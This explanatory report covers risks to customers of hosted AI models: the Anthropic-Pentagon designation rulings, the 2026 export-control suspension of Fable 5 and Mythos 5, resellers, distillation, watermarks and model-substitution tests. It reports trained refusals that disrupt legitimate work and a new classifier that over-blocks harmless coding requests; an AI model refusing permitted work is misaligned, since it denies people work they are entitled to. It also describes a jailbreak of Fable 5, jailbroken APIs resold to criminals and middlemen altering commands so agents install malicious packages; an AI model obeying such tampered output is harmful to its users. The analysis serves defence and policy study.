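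More worryingly for a customer, Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If so, a commander who wanted to respect the contract might have to wait for the company's answer during an operation. This differs from a remote off switch because Claude would keep working in the meantime. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in military decisions beyond its usage limits.

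If Anthropic had ended the relationship, the static copies would have kept running unless someone removed them, and Anthropic would presumably have had to go to court to stop their use. The government could also have tried to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, an option that an insurer or a hospital doesn't have.

### Why the two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and each designation went to a different court. The older law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. Section 4713, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

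Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the bans challenged in her court on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252 and that the designation was arbitrary. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her evidence included an e-mail Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, the government was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model at the time. Lin thought neither the e-mail nor the discussions made sense if officials believed the company was a saboteur. She accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, but held that it couldn't punish Anthropic in this way.

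The designation under section 4713 remained in force after the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the supply of AI during an active military conflict.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas and Rao read "manipulate" to include openly training a model to refuse requests, even for good reasons, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They could therefore accept that Anthropic had no remote switch and still find a risk that Claude wouldn't do what the Department needed. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

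The rulings on the two definitions are therefore compatible, but the courts disagreed about why the Department had acted. Lin found that the Department had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

They also disagreed about whether the Department's failure to consult Anthropic beforehand mattered. Lin thought it did, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Department's mistaken belief that it could control deployed models. The majority in Washington considered any such error harmless, since Anthropic later presented its objections and the Department rejected them. Lin's point seems stronger on the narrow question of whether a provider can disable a model in use. The Department's main technical fear was wrong, and talking to its own cloud companies might have been enough to correct it.

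The majority's best argument concerns delay. The 2018 law requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every major contractor's every use of Claude. A narrower ban, on uses where a refusal could cost lives, might have addressed much of the risk, but someone would first have had to identify those uses.

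Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because the law lists it alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. In her view, the word wasn't meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

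On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

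### What this means for other customers

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover almost any company that trains its own models, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and the reading makes no exception for good intentions. Developers that release open weights also train their models to refuse, although their customers can retrain them.

However, the law doesn't require the government to ban all these companies, because an agency head must first determine that an exclusion is necessary. The appeals court also relied on facts particular to Anthropic, including its refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause and the dispute over the overseas operation. A provider that accepts the clause is probably safe from designation in practice, even though its model may refuse requests and its next version may contain hidden faults. The ruling therefore gives the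 Department a strong bargaining tool, but other buyers can learn little from a designation about whether a model is technically secure.

Private customers can't use this law, but it can affect those that sell to the government. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that sells software to the Department needs to know at least which models its products contain and which of its suppliers use Claude.

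The table compares Anthropic's power over Claude Gov with a provider's usual power over a customer of its API.

| What the provider might do | Claude Gov | Ordinary API | How a customer can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or stop the copy in use | Anthropic couldn't | Provider can | Run a static copy on servers the customer controls |
| Shape the next version | Anthropic could, but the Department tested each version | Provider can | Test each version and keep the old one until the new one passes |
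| Refuse further service | Anthropic could, subject to its contracts | Provider can, subject to its contract | Agree on a fixed term, long notice and service during disputes |

A customer that wants to rule out remote changes needs technical checks as well as the provider's promise. It can record the model file's digital fingerprint on delivery and compare it regularly, block the server's connections to the provider, and refuse automatic updates to the surrounding software. It should also test whether the model still starts after a long period offline, in case it depends on a licence key that expires. A customer using an ordinary API can do none of this. Its contract can require notice before the provider changes the model or its filters, but it would have to detect a breach from the model's behaviour.

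When the provider releases a new version, the customer can ask it to list what it has trained the model to refuse and to report changes to that list. This would have helped the public health agency, whose legitimate work ran into restrictions meant for the general public. The right to fine-tune a model also helps if a refusal interferes with the customer's work. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Department needs military AI systems that it can have modified and upgraded. A list of refusals won't reveal deliberate sabotage, so for the most dangerous tasks the customer also needs a person or a separate system that can catch a bad answer.

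Contracts help most against a refusal of service. If a provider insists on limits, the customer should get written answers about borderline uses before it depends on the model, and the contract should name who settles disputes. The contract can also require the provider to keep serving the customer until the dispute is settled, except in cases of clearly illegal use. For example, an insurer could accept a ban on using Claude to deny claims without human review, as long as the provider couldn't cut off its claims department overnight in a disagreement over what counts as review.

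## When a government order removes a model from sale

A contract that requires a provider to keep serving a customer during a dispute can't require it to disobey the government. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

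### From launch to recall in three days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. The order suspended access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

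The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's location and credit card, but neither reveals citizenship. Blocking foreign addresses would have let through a Canadian engineer in Seattle and shut out an American in Toronto. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

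| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers only |
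| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases Sol to the public |

Mythos 5 came back first, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce avoided the nationality problem by approving whole organisations. Its letter exempted the listed organisations and both their foreign employees and Anthropic's (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

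### How using a model can count as an export

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If a company in Ohio shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer who isn't a permanent resident, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to India, even though the designs never leave the building. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

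It is much less clear that someone who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might want to control:

- The weights fit the export rules best. But Anthropic keeps them on its own servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect its foreign employees.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker reason to stop a foreign accountant from asking about a spreadsheet.
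- Access to the running model is what the June order appeared to restrict. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American hosted software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a customer who sends a prompt sees neither the weights nor the source code. Commerce could respond that distillation lets a rival extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly work out the source code from it. The essay also calls it odd that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China in an order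 that covered every foreigner.

The government can stop a hosted model quickly because one company controls every copy that customers use. Anthropic's servers were a physical chokepoint, which critics at the R Street Institute argued export controls need in order to work. Their argument is a good objection to controlling software that people can copy. The June order disabled a product that customers were already using, whereas an export ban on machine tools does not stop the ones already in foreign factories.

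### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government may have had a second reason. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* mentions reports of earlier worries that organisations connected to China had access to Mythos.

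Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up minor vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic repeated the work with them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that, including the company's small, cheap Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the ban denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

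Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and sided with Anthropic. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration wanted to export advanced AI chips to China. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

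The government's best argument is that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and settle the technical merits later, a view Loveless (2026) sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. This argument makes sense if a delay of a few days could do great harm. It is less convincing here because other models with the same ability stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

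Officials have published no technical evidence that would settle the matter. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This doesn't prove the order was baseless, because strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

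The order did lead Anthropic to fix the vulnerability. The company trained a new safety classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the product came back somewhat more restrictive. A deadline for the repair might have achieved the same result without the shutdown.

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases, because every provider's models are vulnerable to them. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique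 would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, but comparing a jailbroken model with what is already available is a sensible test when deciding whether to remove it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the vetting order

OpenAI faced a milder intervention with its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview and that it planned a general release within weeks. It also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Sol hadn't crossed the company's own threshold for critical cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. The administration later approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, according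 to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI linked the limited release to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), the executive order Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. It gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme, so the scheme didn't exist yet when OpenAI limited Sol.

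The administration finished the framework in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

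Developers may not feel free to decline. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report that the government had taken over choosing who gets Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, though the White House still called participation voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

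Vetting a model before release, though, harms customers much less than recalling it. A firm that waits 13 days for Sol can keep using its current model. Its main disadvantage is that a rival may be among the 20 approved customers and get Sol first.

### What customers lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, about ten times the 44 hours of annual downtime in the earlier example of 100 firms. But it had been on sale for only three days, and few careful businesses would have built a live product on it by then. A bank that tests each new model for a month would still have been using an older one, which Anthropic kept running.

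The shutdown hit hardest those customers that had switched to Fable 5 immediately, including any whose software automatically adopts the latest model, a risk that Greenberg Traurig points out. Their requests would have failed until someone changed the model's name, and the shutdown came on a Friday evening in America, when it was already night in Europe. Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement, since Anthropic already sent it the requests that Fable 5's safeguards flagged. But in Franco's tests, jailbreaks succeeded about twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, so the government's action against one jailbreak may have made some products easier to attack.

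The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June. Legion was building Fable 5 into its products, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

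Legion had good reason to describe the harm in strong terms, because it planned to ask the court for an emergency order. It had presumably run its business on older models until three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion also argued that it was losing competitive ground, but every rival that used Fable 5 lost access at the same time. The shutdown probably wasted some of Legion's work and left developers idle without threatening its existing product. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but that claim was little help once the government had ordered Anthropic to stop providing it. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, which probably made it harder for Legion to get a ruling on whether they were lawful.

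There is little evidence of wider disruption. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, but *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) names no hospital where a system stopped. The UK's AI Security Institute did lose access while evaluating the models. It had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the order shut out one of the few bodies equipped to find further jailbreaks.

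The result would have been very different if Commerce had acted six months after the launch, when thousands of products might have depended on Fable 5, or if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. A customer can prepare for an order like the one in June by keeping an older model tested and ready. The customer would need a second provider to prepare for an order against a whole company, and a foreign model or downloaded weights to prepare for one against all American providers.

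To enforce such an order without shutting the model down worldwide, a provider would have to collect proof of citizenship from its users. Those records would be a new target for thieves.

### When providers withdraw by choice

Providers also cut off customers by country or ownership without a specific order. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July, which gave them about two weeks. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, including China, wherever the company operates. A Chinese group's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude.

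These limits cause less collateral damage than the June order did because providers can check a billing address or a company's ownership more easily than each user's nationality. They still have serious gaps, as the fraudulent accounts used for distillation showed. But they can be harsher for the customers they target. In June, everyone could switch to Opus 4.8, whereas a customer barred because of its ownership loses access to all of the provider's models, with no date for getting it back.

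A provider can also exclude a foreign user from the start. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving the UK's AI Security Institute pre-release access for testing, although similar American organisations got it. Anthropic reportedly made this choice itself, but because the American framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether government pressure played a part.

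### How other countries responded

Britain and the European Union first asked for exemptions. Reports suggested that Washington wouldn't grant Britain's request, according to Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

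Many politicians concluded that their countries needed AI of their own. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European researchers called for massive joint investment, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A trade agreement might deter an order like the one in June, but an ordinary contract with Anthropic would have helped a European customer no more than Legion's contract helped Legion.

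On 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed a package that includes the Cloud and AI Development Act. One of its aims is to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public services, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. It also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. But only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, Nolan reports, and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". More data centres wouldn't by themselves have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic would still have controlled the weights.

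Most European companies seem to have been less alarmed than their governments. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found experts largely agreed that businesses still choose AI mainly for its performance and value. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, sees more concern in industries of geopolitical importance. Some large firms spread their risk by using models from several countries, which makes them less vulnerable to an order by any one government. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen from China alongside American and European models, and Renault uses Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek.

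## Stolen, resold and substituted access

Providers can't always stop a country or company they refuse to serve from using their models. Resellers offer the same models to people the providers have barred, often below the official price. This trade casts doubt on the assumption behind hosting as a safeguard, that the provider knows who is using the model, and on customers' assumption that they get the model they pay for.

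### What thieves and resellers sell

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with every request. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the provider bills the customer. Keys can leak through published code or malicious software, such as the tampered versions of LiteLLM. A thief who takes over a company's cloud account may also be able to use the models sold there, and the charges appear on the company's ordinary cloud bill.

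Metering can make a stolen key expensive for the customer it belongs to. If a thief used one to run 50 agents that each read 10 million tokens a day, at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million, the customer would owe $1,000 a day. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen key for three weeks, which would cost $21,000 at this rate. A monthly spend limit of $2,000 would stop the thief after two days, but it would also stop the customer's own product until someone replaced the key and raised the limit.

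Subscriptions attract resellers because the fee is flat. The agent in the earlier price comparison uses about $2.90 worth of tokens a day, or $87 a month at list price. If a $25 seat allowed that much use, a reseller could sell those tokens at half the list price for about $43 and keep $18. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper about training cybersecurity models, describes a cross-border grey market in accounts for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Its team studied the market as a cheap source of text from those models.

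### Who buys resold access

Some of the buyers are criminals. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. The attacks are cheap largely because attackers combine widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to the agency, as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

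The provider sees an attacker who buys this way as part of the reseller's traffic. It can ban the reseller's account, but the attacker can go to another reseller or download an open model, so closing the resellers would probably hinder these attackers without stopping them. The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin reports the agency's warning that AI can find in minutes a key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

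Other sellers package a model for criminals. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. The services ran either on uncensored models or on public APIs with jailbreaks added. Buyers of services that use the jailbroken APIs don't need an account with the model provider or any skill at jailbreaking.

Many buyers of resold access are researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for services that resell frontier models in restricted regions without disclosing where they get them. In papers from two 2024 conferences, the study found 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 of them through a shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted. Excluding a country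 therefore pushes some legitimate users towards sellers who hide them from the provider. The sellers are also hard to hold to account, because 15 of the 17 services were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was written.

Vetting customers individually doesn't fully solve the problem either. The provider vets an organisation, but the organisation then decides which employees and contractors can use the model and how well to protect its keys. Any restricted programme has this weakness, though the reported worries that organisations connected to China had access to Mythos are thin evidence of unauthorised use.

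### Copying a model through its answers

Bulk access is also useful for distillation. As *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the copier sends the hosted model many prompts for a task such as coding, collects the answers, and fine-tunes its own model on the pairs until that model responds in much the same way.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. The accusation concerns how much the companies copied, but the evidence described earlier is divided on how much they gained from it.

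A provider that suspects copying can look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its model's answers. In a common design, software uses the previous token to pick a random-looking "green" part of the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token next. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and calculate

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

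where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 400 tokens should contain about 200 green ones. A text with 240 has a z of 40 ÷ 10 = 4, which ordinary text would reach only about once in 30,000 times. A model trained on watermarked answers may pick up the same preference, so the provider can run this count on a rival's output.

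Dang and colleagues concluded that watermarks weren't ready for use because they reduced the quality of answers moderately to significantly, depending on the method and the model. Every customer would get these worse answers. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but decided against using it, partly because feedback suggested that people would use the service less. Someone copying a model can also weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers before training on them.

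### What other countermeasures cost honest customers

Providers more often rely on the measures described earlier, such as identity checks, bans, limits that rise slowly, and exclusion by country. Most customers in supported countries face some paperwork and a wait, but a researcher in China with no connection to the military or a rival developer can lose access altogether.

Some countermeasures also make it harder for customers to check what they are buying. For example, providers restricted access to token probabilities to protect their weights, but those probabilities can help a customer detect a substituted model. The lost check was imperfect, because small numerical differences between machines interfered with such tests in work cited by Zhou and colleagues. Similarly, hiding a model's reasoning keeps valuable training material from distillers, but it leaves customers paying for text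 they can't count.

### Do resellers deliver the right model?

Zhou and colleagues use the term "service integrity" for the two conditions set out earlier, that the answers match the contracted model's and that the bill matches actual use. The first condition covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a service that made the model reason at needless length would break it even if the answer was correct and the token count was accurate.

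Early evidence of a problem came from open-weight models. In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues, whose work Zhou and colleagues review, tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 endpoints differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. More recent audits cover closed models and less official sellers.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Half of the resellers charged less than the official price. For each model, the study used 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. It asked each question five times through the reseller and five times through the official API. Nine resellers differed in accuracy from the official API on at least one model. In the worst case, the reseller's "Opus 5" got 41% of its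 answers right, compared with 100% for the official one.

Seven of these nine resellers were in the cheaper half. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link between price and quality is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues found no such link among the shadow APIs, one of which charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A low price is a reason for suspicion, but paying a reseller the official price or more offers little protection.

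A reseller's test results can also change within weeks. When Wu and colleagues repeated their test 11 to 18 days later, six resellers failed again, three that had failed now passed, and two failed for the first time. One of those two charged the official price. The model it sold as GPT-6 Astra had matched the real one in the first round but was 25 percentage points less accurate in the second. When asked the same question about Super Bowl LX, played in February 2026, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the game hadn't happened yet. An older model may have been answering some of the requests.

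Neither failing nor passing the test is conclusive. A reseller might use the right model but fail because it adds its own instructions, which can change the answers a great deal. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after they removed one instruction about refusing. A reseller can also pass while substituting a cheaper model for some of the answers. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with GPT-6 Luna's, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when half were replaced.

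Shadow APIs also did badly when tested by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models to find the closest match. In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted eight models at each of three popular services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints didn't match the advertised model. On endpoints the team had set up itself, the method wrongly flagged those serving the correct model 3% of the time. At that rate, such errors would account for less than one of the 11 mismatches on average.

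Some of the mismatches are hard to explain as simple fraud. In four cases, the fingerprint pointed to a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. On two services, the model offered as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly have scored so well. The method can identify only models on its reference list, so these services may have used a stronger model that wasn't on it.

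A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning to save money. The model also looked safer through the shadow APIs. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers to one type of jailbreak had an average harmfulness of 0.90 from the official API and about 0.67 from the shadow APIs. A security team that tested its defences through one of these services could seriously underestimate the risk of the real model.

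The customer loses money as well. In a rough early measurement of GPT-5 on a set of science questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the official API's output was worth $14.84 at official prices, while the output from the three shadow APIs was worth between $5.35 and $7.77.

### Does the bill match the use?

The official API reported 36 input tokens for one short question, while three of the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested reported more than 4,400, mostly at the cheaper rate for cached text. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, that difference would raise the input cost of a million such questions from $72 to more than $800. A fourth reseller reported a similar surplus, and a fifth reported about 59,500 extra tokens per request for Opus 5.

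The extra tokens may be real. A reseller that adds the same long instructions to every request would produce a fixed, mostly cached surplus like those at the first four. A reseller could also invent the extra tokens, and the customer, who sees only the reported number, can't tell which happened.

Wu and colleagues could compare the account balance before and after the test at six resellers. The charges matched the reported use to the cent, so the resellers had applied their price lists correctly. But one of the six had reported a surplus of more than 4,000 tokens, so its customers paid for tokens they hadn't sent. Sending the same request to the official API and comparing the token counts would have revealed this, but checking an invoice against the price list would not.

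### What a middleman can read and change

Encryption protects a request on its way to the reseller and again on its way to the provider, but the reseller's computer decrypts it in between. The reseller can therefore read and copy prompts, which could expose a customer's data, and edit answers, which could make the customer's system easier to attack. The risk of attack is greatest when an agent acts on an answer that nobody has read. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) gives the example of an intermediary that changes an installation command so that the agent installs a malicious software package with a similar name.

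Wu and colleagues looked for tampering of this kind in 3,332 answers to harmless requests about code and software installation, and confirmed no cases. This is good evidence that the resellers weren't tampering with everyone's answers. But the tests didn't include more valuable targets, such as agents with access to passwords, and a dishonest reseller could wait for one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites another study that documented real abuse by intermediaries.

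Four resellers returned instructions to use a tool even though the request had forbidden tools. Of the 30 instructions, 24 came from a single reseller, and none appeared in the second round. The instructions may have been errors in translating between formats. Customers can protect themselves by having their own software reject any tool use they haven't allowed.

Providers and intermediaries could make tampering easier to detect. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the provider add a digital signature to the parts of an answer that an agent will act on. Signing the whole answer would cause false alarms, because honest gateways often reformat it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* instead proposes that the gateway forward requests inside protected hardware that its operator can't interfere with. The customer's software could check which program was running there before accepting an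 answer. Both methods protect the answer on its way to the customer, but neither proves that the provider ran the right model.

### The test a customer can run

Among the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only one lets a customer check for substitution without the provider's help. It is the test that Gao and colleagues used on the Llama endpoints, called model equality testing, and it works as follows:

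1. The customer sends the service a set of prompts, several times each, and keeps the answers as set A.
2. It sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and keeps those answers as set B.
3. It scores how similar the answers to each prompt are, for example by how many characters match, and calculates: gap = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).
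4. It mixes the answers, divides them into two random sets and calculates the gap again, many times over. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two sets probably come from different models.

If the average similarity between answers is 0.62 within set A, 0.60 within set B and 0.55 between the two sets, the gap is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. For two sets from the same model, it should be close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across the distortions that Gao and colleagues tried. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to endpoints they had set up themselves, it missed 19% of substitutions and gave a false alarm 5% of the time when there was no substitution.

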